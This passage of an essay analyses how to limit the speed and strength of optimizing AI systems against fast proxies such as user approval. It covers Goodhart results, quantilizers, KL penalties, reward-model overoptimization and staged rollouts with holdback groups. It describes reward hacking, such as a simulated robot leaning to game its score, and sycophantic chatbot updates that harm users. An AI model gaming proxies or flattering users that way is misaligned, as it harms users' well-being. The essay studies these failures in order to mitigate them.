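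An optimizer driven by a fast proxy is in a different situation. In the equation above, nothing moves x except the corrections, so a company that does nothing leaves the error where it is. A proxy such as approval keeps pushing whether or not anyone is correcting. If it adds v to the error every month, the equation becomes

x′(t) = v − k x(t − τ),

and the error settles at v/k, where the push and the correction cancel out. At the largest k that avoids swings, v/k is e × τ × v, or 2.7 delays' worth of pushing. With a 12-month delay, users would permanently live with the harm from 33 months of optimization, even though the correction was working smoothly.

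To keep that permanent error below a limit L, the speed must stay below L/(eτ). For the cafeteria, that is about 0.06 kcal a week, compared with the earlier limit of 0.15. The earlier limit was higher because it assumed that the manager would stop altogether at the first sign of weight gain, while here the manager goes on following the sales figures and adjusts the menu as the weights come in. (This is arithmetic on the equation, and a cleverer controller that estimated v could cancel it, as long as v stayed the same.)

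### Gradient descent with late gradients

Most AI training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly computes the slope of the model's error, called the *gradient*, and uses it to adjust the model's parameters in the direction that reduces the error fastest. When many computers share the work, some gradients arrive late, after the model has already moved on by several steps. Arjevani, Shamir and Srebro (2018), in *A Tight Convergence Analysis for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Delayed Updates*, prove how much this delay slows training when every gradient is τ steps old.

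Convergence is guaranteed if the step size is at most 1/(20μ(τ + 1)), where μ is the greatest curvature of the error function and τ is the delay in steps. A delay of 51 steps therefore makes the permitted step 52 times smaller than it would be with no delay, the same factor as in the delay-adjusted limit above. The 20 comes from the method of proof, and somewhat larger steps may also be safe.

Without noise, an optimizer whose gradients arrive τ steps late can have an error as large as if it had used only one in every τ gradients. It then does no better than an optimizer that takes one full step, waits for the gradient, and takes another. Arjevani and colleagues also prove that no standard gradient method can avoid a slowdown proportional to τ. I think this favours product teams making one large change and waiting for its effects, which is about as fast as making many small changes continuously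 and makes it much easier to trace a harm to the change that caused it.

When each gradient contains a lot of random error, the optimizer needs many steps to average it out anyway, and eventually the delay makes almost no difference. Measurements of well-being are very noisy, so this could apply to them, but reaching that point takes far more than τ × μ/λ steps, where λ is the smallest curvature. If the delay is a year and the curvatures differ by a factor of ten, that means far more than ten years. The theorem also covers only how good the final model is, not what users go through while it is being optimized.

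These proofs cover only convex quadratic (bowl-shaped) functions, though many functions look like that close to their minimum. A bigger limitation for our purposes is that they cover only delayed gradients of the right objective. The results apply to a company that optimizes for well-being using feedback that arrives a year late. If a company optimizes for approval instead, its gradients can all arrive on time and still point away from well-being.

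### Where these limits can go wrong

The delay-adjusted limit depends on r, and nobody knows r for a real product. Engineers have the same trouble with *safe Bayesian optimization*, a family of methods for tuning a machine by trial and error without ever trying a dangerous setting. The best-known algorithm, SafeOpt, has a proof of safety that requires an upper bound on how irregular the machine's response can be. *PACSBO* (2024) explains that too high a bound makes the algorithm overcautious and too low a bound can make it unsafe. According to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), apparently every earlier implementation used a rule of thumb instead, usually a constant such as 2, and so lost the guarantee.

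*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) proposes using a limit on how steeply the response can change, which engineers can interpret more easily. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) replies that this limit is about as hard to estimate. If people can't find such bounds for machines they can test all day, they are unlikely to find r for the loneliness of a chatbot's users.

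The best evidence for a value of r is probably a change of that size whose late effects someone has already measured. If a platform has compared two versions for a year, in a test large enough to detect harm, and found none, moving the same distance in a similar direction is a reasonable risk. When in doubt, it seems better to guess low, because in the two-attribute model, running at half the best speed in the table lowers the 57-month average by 0.3, while doubling that speed lowers it by 0.7.

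All the calculations so far assume that harm grows smoothly, but it can also jump suddenly at a threshold. Some systems can tolerate any level of outside pressure if it changes slowly enough. If it changes faster than what *Rate-Induced Tipping* (2021) calls a critical rate, they fail to keep up and abruptly move to a different state. Earlier work cited in *Detecting transient rate-tipping using Steklov averages and Lyapunov vectors* (2017) derives such a rate from how far a system may stray from its stable state while the pressure rises steadily. This seems to be the closest established theory comes to r/(τ + δ).

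Other systems do have a dangerous level. In experiments described in *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021), the faster the pressure rose, the further it got past that level before the system tipped. A slower optimizer would therefore have less distance to retrace, but it could still cross the level. If well-being collapsed for good at a = 7, designers moving at 0.1 per month would still reach that point, only later. A pace limit gives people time to react to a warning, so it helps little if the first warning is the collapse or if they have already passed the threshold.

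Philosophers and mathematicians also disagree about when optimizing a proxy does harm. Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that compactness is the wrong condition. It is too weak because it guarantees harm only if some omitted attribute can fall far enough. In one of Neth's examples, compactness holds, but fully optimizing one of two attributes raises utility from 4 to 4.25 because the other can't fall below zero. Compactness is also too strong because it rules out any utility function with a floor, and optimizing a proxy can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

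Neth suggests a condition called *Actual Balance*, which seems easier to check against a real case. It holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every possible world where that attribute is at its minimum is worse than today's. The two-attribute model meets this condition, because U is 11.8 at the start and at most 10 without well-being. The condition would fail if the chatbot had started at a = 3 and w = 3, with room to improve both, because even pushing approval as far as possible would then raise U from 6 to 10. A crude proxy is therefore less dangerous for a product that is bad in every respect than for one that already serves its users well.

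In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that optimizing a measure can become harmful when the gap between the measure and the goal has a long tail, meaning that very large gaps are not too rare. A related paper, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025), adds a benign case, in which the measure eventually gives no further information about the goal but the goal still reaches its maximum. A company in the benign case would gain nothing from a pace limit. But a company needs data on extreme cases to tell which situation it is in, and a cautious company has little such data.

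A proxy that includes every attribute can still be dangerous. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) consider proxies that rise with everything people care about but weigh the trade-offs wrongly. In their example, a restaurant's AI manager values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Some proxies that increase with both are highest where the manager has sacrificed satisfaction completely. In the two-attribute model, a proxy of 3a + w leads to a = 9.5 and a utility of 12.6, about as bad as running at 0.4 a month. Cross and colleagues show that very bad proxies exist, but don't estimate how likely training is to produce one.

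Neth's other, more practical objection is that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's procedure requires the human to know how much each attribute contributes to utility in each new state, but people use proxies because they can't measure such things. Neth discusses a less demanding rule, "chill optimization", which is to pursue the proxy until things get worse and then stop. The designers in the two-attribute model follow this rule. Neth points out that it can fail when effects are delayed, or when something other than the optimizer is making things worse. A pace limit reduces the damage from the delay, but it doesn't help the designers work out whether their chatbot caused the decline. At 0.1 a month, they would have almost five years of other events to rule out.

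## Limiting how hard a model is optimized

A company that has chosen a safe speed for training still needs a way to enforce it. The obvious tools are mild optimization methods, most of which keep a model close to a *base*, a source of behaviour that people already trust, such as an earlier version of the model or a record of what skilled people do. These methods limit how far the model moves from the base rather than how fast it moves, so how often the company changes the base can matter more than how strict each limit is.

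### Quantilizers

A *quantilizer* picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of the options that the base would produce. For example, with q = 0.1, the cafeteria manager could ask an experienced cook for 100 menus, rank them by predicted sales, and draw one at random from the top ten. A maximizer would search every possible menu, including ones no cook would write.

Jessica Taylor proposed the method in 2015. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the research institute where Taylor worked, gives the main guarantee: the expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times the base's, and that of a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. The proof takes one line. If the base picks option a with probability P(a), the quantilizer picks it with probability at most P(a)/q. So if C(a) is the option's hidden cost, which is never negative, then

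expected cost ≤ Σ (P(a)/q) × C(a) = (the base's expected cost)/q.

If 1 in 1,000 of the cook's menus would make people ill, at most 1 in 100 of the chosen menus will, however misleading the sales forecasts are. This limit holds even if the manager doesn't know which menus are bad or why.

In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) explains that quantilization gives the best available guarantee when the proxy can overrate an option by any amount but underrate it only by a limited amount. If the proxy can also underrate options by any amount, only copying the base distribution has any guarantee, because the base's average may be acceptable thanks to a few excellent options that the quantilizer skips.

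The guarantee also requires a base with a low hidden cost. The forum post *When to use quantilization* gives the intuition that teachers may forget to mention some mistakes, but shouldn't leave out the ones they often make themselves. Late harm weakens this argument because teachers may make the same mistake for years without finding out.

Carey also tried quantilizers on three computer games with flawed proxies. In one, a simulated one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards but was scored on how far it leaned forwards. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced a robot that leaned over and fell. Quantilizers that learned from human play got better true scores than reinforcement learning in all three games. However, they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. These are small tests, and they support quantilizing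 over maximizing more strongly than they support quantilizing over plain imitation.

### Best-of-n sampling

*Best-of-n sampling* is a close relative that is easy to use with a chatbot. The model writes n answers to a prompt, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The KL divergence from the base is about

log n − (n − 1)/n,

which is 1.84 nats for n = 16. (A nat is the unit of divergence when the logarithm is natural.) The divergence grows slowly, reaching only 5.9 nats at n = 1,000. In the experiment where Anthropic's reward model chose among up to 32 answers, it was at most 2.5 nats, so the experiment is weak evidence about what heavier optimization would do.

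Best-of-n also limits expected harm. The chosen answer can't do more harm than all n answers combined, so its expected harm is at most n times that of a single answer from the base. Best-of-16 therefore has the same worst case as a quantilizer with q = 1/16, but the quantilizer's average pick scores higher, at the 97th percentile of the base's answers compared with the 94th for best-of-16. This fits another of Taylor's results, that quantilizing gives the highest proxy score for a given cap on how much more likely any option can become.

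### How far is too far

The best-known measurements of overoptimization come from Gao and colleagues' experiments in 2022, in which a large "gold" reward model stood in for human judgment. The gold model had 6 billion parameters, and the proxy models that learned from it had between 3 million and 3 billion. For best-of-n, the gold score followed

R(d) = d (α − βd),

where d is again the square root of the divergence. It peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and it held.

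Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models learned almost nothing. A larger language model gained less from the training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Reinforcement learning diverged far more than best-of-n for a similar gain, so a divergence limit that suits one method can be wrong for the other.

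Some newer methods, called direct alignment algorithms, train a language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that they also overoptimize, following the same curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning. Correcting for the length of answers did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

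The other advance concerns data. Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the amount of data affects the curve. Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Their theory says that the true gain from a divergence budget of K nats is at most

σ √(2K),

where σ is the standard deviation of true scores among the base's answers. A second limit grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and whichever limit is lower applies. The predicted dependence on data fitted the results well, though for the smallest proxy model a plain logarithm fitted about equally well.

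Under this formula, 2 nats of optimization can improve the result by at most two standard deviations, and doubling that limit takes 8 nats. Most of the benefit comes early, so optimizing mildly gives up less of it than one might expect.

In all of these experiments, another model judged the answers immediately. A late harm could make the true peak come much earlier than the gold score indicates.

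### KL penalties in current training

In RLHF, engineers usually limit divergence with a penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the standard objective, which is to maximize

average reward − β × KL(model ‖ base).

The base is often the model before reinforcement learning, and a larger β keeps the new model closer to it. At the exact optimum, each answer's probability is its probability under the base multiplied by exp(score/β), then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. If all scores lie within a range S, no answer can become more than exp(S/β) times as likely as it was under the base. With S = 1 and β = 0.5, that limit is 7.4 times. A KL penalty on a bounded reward therefore gives a guarantee much like a quantilizer's, but an unbounded reward has no such cap.

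In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like stopping early. It made the gold score level off sooner but did not raise the score at any given divergence.

Researchers now disagree about how much to rely on a divergence budget. Aouad and colleagues call it the consensus recipe. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it a "last-resort hedge", because it limits the damage from a bad proxy without improving the proxy. The paper also notes that some recent large training runs for reasoning models used no KL penalty. At least one of them used rewards based on fixed rules, such as whether an answer is correct. Correctness is a much better proxy for what people want from a maths problem than approval is for what they want from a companion, so those runs are a poor precedent for training on approval.

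*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* recommends both limiting drift and changing the reward itself, since milder optimization can't fix an unreliable reward and a better reward can still fail if optimized hard enough. When harms appear late, improving the reward usually has to wait for slow data, so until then developers have to rely mainly on limiting drift.

### Early stopping and impact penalties

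Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule that lets an engineer decide when to stop training without measuring the true reward along the way. They describe a model's behaviour by how often it takes each action in each situation. A change in behaviour then has a length and a direction, and a reward has a direction too. The engineer supplies θ, the largest angle that could separate the proxy from the true reward.

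Training starts by moving in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. When it runs into the limits of what is possible, it has to turn, and the proxy then rises more slowly for each unit of movement. The rule is to stop once

proxy gain per unit of movement < sin θ × the steepest possible gain.

Suppose training moves at an angle φ to the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest. The proxy gain is then cos φ times the steepest possible. The direction that raises the true reward fastest may be a further θ away, so the true reward can be falling only if φ + θ is more than 90°, which is when cos φ is less than sin θ. With θ = 30°, training therefore stops when the proxy gain falls below half of the steepest possible, and with θ = 60° it stops when the gain falls below 87%.

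In the simulated environments, the rule prevented every fall in the true reward, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The guarantee no longer holds if the engineer's θ is too small.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate in advance the point where optimization becomes harmful, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a principled limit. The stopping rule avoids this problem only if somebody knows θ. For a late harm, the best estimate of θ probably comes from a slow test of an earlier version, which shows how far approval and well-being diverged for that version.

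*Impact penalties* discourage a system from changing the world more than its task requires. In attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed in 2020, the system loses reward when an action changes its ability to pursue a set of other goals, compared with doing nothing. This can stop a robot from breaking a vase as it crosses a room. It offers less protection against late harms, because the penalty covers only effects that the system can predict and that change its ability to pursue one of the chosen goals.

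### How mildness compounds

Taylor's guarantee covers one round of quantilization from one base. Suppose a company trains each release as a 0.1-quantilizer of the previous one. The first release can have at most 10 times the original base's hidden harm, the second at most 10 times the first release's, and so on. After five releases, about as many as GPT-4o had in a year, the bound is 100,000 times the original base's hidden harm. If the detection delay is a year, all five come out before anyone knows how much harm the first one did.

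To keep the combined bound at 10, each of the five releases needs a q of 0.1^(1/5), or about 0.63, so each release may discard only the worst-scoring 37% of what the previous version would have done.

| Releases within one detection delay | Combined bound if each has q = 0.1 | q per release that keeps the bound at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 0.79 |

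(This arithmetic extends Taylor's theorem and is not a published result. MIRI does report Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, where a similar multiplication can occur.)

The combined bound is a worst case. Harm grows that fast only if every round of selection favours the harmful behaviour, and a harm unrelated to the score wouldn't grow at all. But flattery, for one, seems to be related to the score. If the base's scores follow a normal distribution and the ranking stays the same, one round at q = 0.1 raises the average score by 1.75 standard deviations and five rounds raise it by 4.5. Five rounds therefore give about two and a half times the gain of one round, but the bound is 10,000 times weaker.

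If each release has its own KL budget, a model can still move far from the original base over several releases. Gao and colleagues assume that d, the square root of the KL divergence, adds up from one round of training to the next. Under that assumption, five releases that each use 2 nats end up 50 nats from the original base. Keeping the total at 2 nats would leave only 0.08 nats for each release.

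The company can instead keep the base fixed until the slow signal arrives. The base is a version whose slow tests are complete, and the company holds every release to q = 0.1 relative to it, however many releases there are. When the first release has been in use for a full detection delay and looks safe, it becomes the new base. The product therefore moves by at most a factor of 10, or 2.3 nats, per detection delay. This turns a limit on distance into a limit on pace. Proposition 4 of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell does much the same by limiting how far a robot can travel between updates.

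Developers who judge by fast measurements will tend to favour moving the base sooner. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares several safeguards, including an ordinary KL penalty and "reference resets", which update the base during training. Resets sometimes did better than the ordinary penalty. The paper's own method, which penalizes steep gradients and uses no base, did best in most cases. These are sensible ways to get better answers from a flawed reward model, but the tests could not detect a harm that takes a year to appear.

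Freezing the base is also awkward when a company replaces its model entirely. A newly trained model may phrase everything differently, and these harmless differences in wording use up the KL budget. The company could treat the new model as a new base, but it would then have to rerun the slow tests from the beginning.

### Heavy tails and rare conversations

A KL limit can fail even within a single release. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values are not very rare, a model can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no divergence from the base model and still be no more useful than it.

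For example, suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t². The base model gets a reward above 1,000 once in a million answers, and those rewards average 2,000. A model that gets such rewards once in 100 answers, but otherwise behaves like the base model, gains about 20 points on average, and its divergence is only 0.08 nats. Rewards above a million average two million, so getting one in every 100,000 answers gives the same 20-point gain with a divergence of only 0.00015 nats.

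A quantilizer would prevent this because it limits how much more likely each answer can become, whereas KL divergence is an average over all answers. With q = 0.1, no answer can become more than 10 times as likely, so the once-in-a-million answer could appear at most once in 100,000 times. This quantilizer's KL divergence is 2.3 nats, nearly 30 times that of the model in the example, so it looks less strict by that measure even though it produces the extreme answer at most a thousandth as often.

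Some evidence suggests that this is not happening in ordinary RLHF. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that their scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one result was ambiguous. When they searched for text with an extreme score, the best they found would have required 13 nats for a gain of 0.03 points. They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of real usefulness, relaxing the penalty can make the model arbitrarily useful, though they acknowledge that independence is doubtful in practice. A bounded reward removes the problem they describe. The predicted chance of a thumbs-up is bounded because it can't exceed 1, but total watch time has no natural upper limit.

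El-Mhamdi and Hoang are more pessimistic, because feedback between an algorithm and its users might create heavy-tailed errors. For such errors, they suggest never selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal. The limit is the top 14% at a correlation of 0.99, and about the top half at 0.9. Selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. If five releases split the 14% limit equally, each would need a q of about 0.68. Below a correlation of 0.71, the rule allows no selection at all. This is too strict if the errors are normally distributed, since selection then always helps a little.

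Even with bounded rewards, a small divergence can cause a large harm. Gao and colleagues note that a well-targeted change can alter a model's behaviour substantially within a small KL budget. Suppose that 1 conversation in 1,000 involves a delusion, and that an update makes the chatbot confirm it every time instead of 1 time in 100. The average divergence from this change is 0.001 × log 100, or about 0.005 nats. On a service with 500 million conversations a week, confirmed delusions would rise from 5,000 to 500,000 a week. A 0.1-quantilizer that chose each reply would still allow up to 50,000. A company can partly address this by setting separate limits for sensitive topics, if it knows which topics those are.

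### A harmful base and less cautious rivals

All of these guarantees are relative to the base, which may already be doing slow harm. A quantilizer based on the recipes of 1950s bakers would have used plenty of trans fat, even at q = 1. Human behaviour is not automatically a safe base, since people can repeat a harmful habit for generations. The remedy is to choose a base that has been through a slow test, or at least to start one before training anything on top of it. Until the results arrive, we can't know how much harm a limit of ten times the base's harm would allow.

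Another common objection is that a developer who limits optimization will lose to one who limits it less. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, argues that quantilizing takes a lot of compute to add only a little optimization, and probably couldn't compete with training a bigger model for longer. A 0.1-quantilizer does have to generate about ten candidates for each one it uses. A developer could reduce the compute needed by training a second model to imitate the selected answers, though the imitation may not keep the quantilizer's guarantee exactly.

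Harder optimization doesn't always make a better product. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study very capable systems that pursue a fixed proxy based on outcomes. Under their assumptions, unrestricted systems tend to cause catastrophes, while limiting their capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results. This is a theorem about an abstract model, and it doesn't give developers the right amount for a real system.

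The objection is strongest during the detection delay. A rival that optimizes harder can have better ratings and more users for a year before its slow results come in, and by then the cautious developer may have lost its customers. The importance of that risk depends on how much the developer would lose by waiting and whether rivals can agree to wait too.

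## Limiting how fast a system is released

Even if a company trains a model only mildly, it still has to decide how many people get the new version and how soon. If it releases the version gradually, an unforeseen harm reaches only a few people at first. With some planning, the company can also detect the harm by comparing people who have the new version with people who don't yet have it.

### The tools

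A company with an update to its chatbot could use these tools, roughly in this order:

1. *A small first cohort.* The company gives the update to a random sample of its users, say 1%.
2. *A minimum observation time.* Nobody else gets the update until the first cohort has used it for as long as the slowest harm of concern takes to show.
3. *Widening in stages.* The update goes to 10% of users and then to everyone, with another wait in between.
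4. *A holdback group on a frozen version.* Some randomly chosen users keep the old version, unchanged, until the last comparison is finished.
5. *A stop rule fixed in advance.* Before launch, the company writes down which results will halt the release and who decides.
6. *A tested rollback.* Engineers practise restoring the old version before they need to.

The company uses the stop rule and the rollback last, if at all, but both have to be ready on launch day. The holdback group also has to exist by then, because nobody can form a clean comparison group from people who already have the update.

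Ratings and usage figures arrive long before the observation period ends. Bad early figures are a good reason to stop, but good ones shouldn't shorten the wait, since they carry no information about a harm that hasn't had time to appear.

Expanding a release in stages matters because rare harms may not appear in a small cohort. If 100,000 people use a system and none are harmed, then by the rule of three the rate of harm could still be as high as 3 in 100,000, or 300 people among 10 million users. A second cohort of a million with no cases would lower that upper limit to 30 people.

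### How growth multiplies exposure

Suppose the number of people using a new companion app doubles every two months, and the app causes a harm that takes twelve months to appear. By the time the harm appears in the first 10,000 users, the number of users has doubled six times, a 64-fold increase to 640,000, and half of them joined in the last two months. In general, if use doubles every T months, exposure grows by a factor of 2^(D/T) during a delay of D months.

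The amount of harm depends on whether people who stop using the app can still avoid it. If the first weeks of use determine whether someone will be harmed, then 100 visible cases in the first cohort imply about 6,300 more to come. If the harm requires a full year of use, withdrawing the app in month 12 spares nearly all of the newer users. In either case, time spent on tracing the harm and acting on it makes the outcome worse, because another six months would bring exposure to 512 times the first cohort.

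A company can also use the formula to cap growth. To keep exposure from more than quadrupling during a twelve-month delay, it would have to slow sign-ups so that use doubles no faster than every six months.

Established products grow more slowly. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million in February 2026. There were 500 million ten months earlier, at the time of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, so the number of users was doubling about once a year. For a product like that, how fast each update reaches users matters more than how fast the number of users grows. The GPT-4o update took two days to go from its first users to all of them.

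### A worked case

Take a chatbot with 10 million users and an update that may lower their well-being by 0.1 standard deviations after a year. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each of two groups is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²,

where d is the effect in standard deviations, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect. With d = 0.1, each group needs about 1,570 people.

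To detect an effect of 0.1, the company needs about 1,570 people per group to answer the survey at the end of the year. In the Character.AI panel, Zhang and colleagues got answers from 37% of their original participants after twelve months. At that rate, the company must recruit about 4,200 people per group. Halving the effect to 0.05 quadruples both numbers, to about 6,300 respondents and 17,000 recruits per group. Short trials understate how many people drop out over a year. Guingrich and Graziano kept 85% of their participants for three weeks, but only 73% remained at a follow-up survey four weeks later.

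Some people will also stop using the product. Of the 439 people who answered Zhang and colleagues' second survey, 108 had stopped using Character.AI. If an update stops affecting people once they leave, and a quarter of each group leaves, the average effect falls from 0.1 to 0.075. The company then needs about 2,800 people per group at follow-up, or 7,500 recruits. It can't drop the people who left from the analysis, because the update may be why they left.

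People who don't answer are a bigger worry. Suppose the unhappiest 5% of those with the update stop answering surveys, while those with the old version stop at random. The average among the people with the update who still answer is then 0.11 standard deviations too high, which is enough to hide the entire harm. A larger sample doesn't help. The company could compare how many people stop answering in each group, and pay a few of them, chosen at random, to answer.

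Here is how three ways of releasing the update compare over the first year:

| | Everyone at once | Everyone except a 1% holdback | 1% of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| People exposed | 10 million | 9.9 million | 100,000 |
| Extra people with very low well-being, if the update is harmful | 112,000 | 111,000 | 1,100 |
| People who wait a year for any benefit | None | 100,000 | 9.9 million |
| Smallest average harm the company would probably detect | No reliable comparison | 0.02 standard deviations | 0.02 standard deviations |

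"Very low" means below the level that 5% of users fall under today. If well-being follows a normal distribution, a drop of 0.1 standard deviations raises that share to about 6.1%. The last row assumes that the company surveys everyone in the smaller group and the same number of people in the larger one, and that 37% answer. A 37% response rate is optimistic for ordinary users, but if only 2% answered, the company could still detect a harm of 0.09, provided that those who answered resembled those who didn't.

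The precision of a comparison depends mainly on the size of the smaller group, so the company learns as much from releasing the update to 1% of users as from withholding it from 1%. Releasing to 1% also prevents much more of any harm, because withholding from 1% exposes 99 times as many people. However, users who don't get the update miss its benefits. If it saves each user two hours a year, limiting it to 1% of users deprives the others of about 20 million hours of savings a year.

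An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A company can count such signs without a survey, but it needs many users to detect a change in how common they are. Detecting a rise from 0.15% to 0.18% takes about 290,000 people per group, and with a cohort of 100,000 a company could reliably detect only a rise of about a third or more. 290,000 people would be about 0.03% of ChatGPT's users.

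OpenAI warns that any system for detecting rare signs produces many false alarms. If half of the flagged users are false alarms, a 20% rise in real cases appears as only a 10% rise in flags, and a comparison of two random groups needs about 1.1 million people in each to detect it. OpenAI also warns that later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones, because its measuring tools keep changing. Measuring both groups at the same time with the same tool avoids that problem.

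### Writing the stop rule

A stop rule has to account for repeated checks. Testing for harm at the 5% level at ten evenly spaced points during the year gives a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. Statisticians correct for this by setting a stricter threshold at each check, about 1% for ten checks. A company might reasonably accept more false alarms than this correction allows, since a needless pause usually does less damage than a missed harm.

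How the company handles an unclear result matters more. With 1,570 people per group, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.07 on either side of the estimate. If measured well-being is 0.05 lower with the update, the interval runs from −0.12 to +0.02. A rule of "widen unless there is significant harm" would let the release go ahead, although the data are compatible with a larger harm than the one the company was worried about. A better rule is to widen only if the interval excludes a fall of 0.1. With groups of this size, one in five harmless updates would fail that test and have to wait for more data.

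Rolling back also gets harder with time. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update within days. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people making their own copies of GPT-4o as OpenAI was retiring it in February 2026, after fans had already saved it from retirement once. A company that withdraws an update after a year will probably face similar resistance, which is easier to handle with 100,000 attached users than with 10 million.

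### How far the comparison with drugs goes

Drug companies already release their products in stages. A phase 1 trial gives a drug to a few dozen people, usually healthy volunteers, to find a tolerable dose. Phase 2 trials involve up to a few hundred patients, and phase 3 trials up to a few thousand, usually with a control group on a placebo or an existing treatment. After approval, companies and regulators collect reports of side effects, and the FDA can order further studies.

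The phases of a drug trial mainly add people and rarely add much time. This is one reason the risks of drugs such as rofecoxib were recognized only after millions of people had taken them. A software company that copied the phases without making each one long enough for the harm to appear would have the same weakness.

A pill also stays the same throughout its trials, but a chatbot company has to freeze both the old version and the updated one for a year. Urgent security fixes can go to both groups of users at once so they don't disturb the comparison. Running old models for a few users costs money, and those users miss out on improvements.

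A company can still release more than one update a year. If it updated every ten weeks, as GPT-4o did, it could start a new 1% cohort with each update and follow each cohort for a year. Five cohorts would be running at any time, and they could share one holdback group. After the first year, everyone else would again get an update every ten weeks, but a year later than they do now. Each comparison would cover all the changes since the holdback group's version, so a harm in the first update would probably show up in all five cohorts, and engineers might have to redo a year of work.

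Software users influence one another in ways that patients taking a heart pill do not. If a chatbot draws people away from their friends, those friends lose company too. When some of them are in the holdback group, which doesn't have the chatbot, comparing the two groups understates the harm. A release to a scattered 1% of users also reaches too few people in any one school or office to change how people there behave, so some effects will appear only at full release.

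Researchers can partly solve this by assigning whole schools or towns to one version. But people in the same school resemble one another, so each person adds less information. With 100 people per school and a typical correlation of 0.02 between schoolmates, the study needs about 4,700 people per group instead of 1,570.

Software is in some ways easier to study than drugs. The company can randomly assign versions to people who would be using the product anyway, it records what they do, and it can withdraw an update in a day. Drug trials protect participants better. Participants have to give informed consent, and large trials often have an independent committee that sees the results as they come in and can recommend stopping. A chatbot company could set up such a committee, which would be a better judge of the stop rule than the team that built the update.

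### What developers do now

In addition to the sycophancy tests, OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o episode to announce even subtle updates, describe their known limitations, and sometimes add an "alpha" phase in which interested users could try a model before launch. It had already been researching emotional reliance on chatbots, but had not yet made that work part of its pre-release checks.

In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future models. In more than 1,000 difficult conversations about emotional reliance, the new GPT-5 model behaved as intended 97% of the time according to an automated grader, up from 50% for the previous version. Clinicians who judged the model's answers agreed only 71–77% of the time, so the right answer is sometimes unclear. By October 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026),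 a safety report on two models, included mental health tests with simulated users and a check on cases that real users had flagged.

These tests are much better than none, but they measure what the model writes, while the harm in the worked case happens to people over a year. A reply that encourages someone to see their friends is a good sign, but it doesn't show that the person did.

Companies also release some products in stages, usually for other reasons. In June 2026, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the Trump administration's request (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) reports that about 20 partners had access and that the government cleared a wide release after further testing. The restricted stage lasted about two weeks. *OpenAI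 begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra went to businesses first in September and had crossed OpenAI's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Later that month, OpenAI pulled another release over security worries (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*).

A feature that lets people share their medical records with ChatGPT had a longer limited release. EMARKETER's *OpenAI's broader 'Health in ChatGPT' rollout tests consumer trust in AI* describes a launch to a limited test group in January 2026, about six months before all eligible US adults could use it. Six months is long enough to learn something about slow effects if OpenAI also follows a comparison group.

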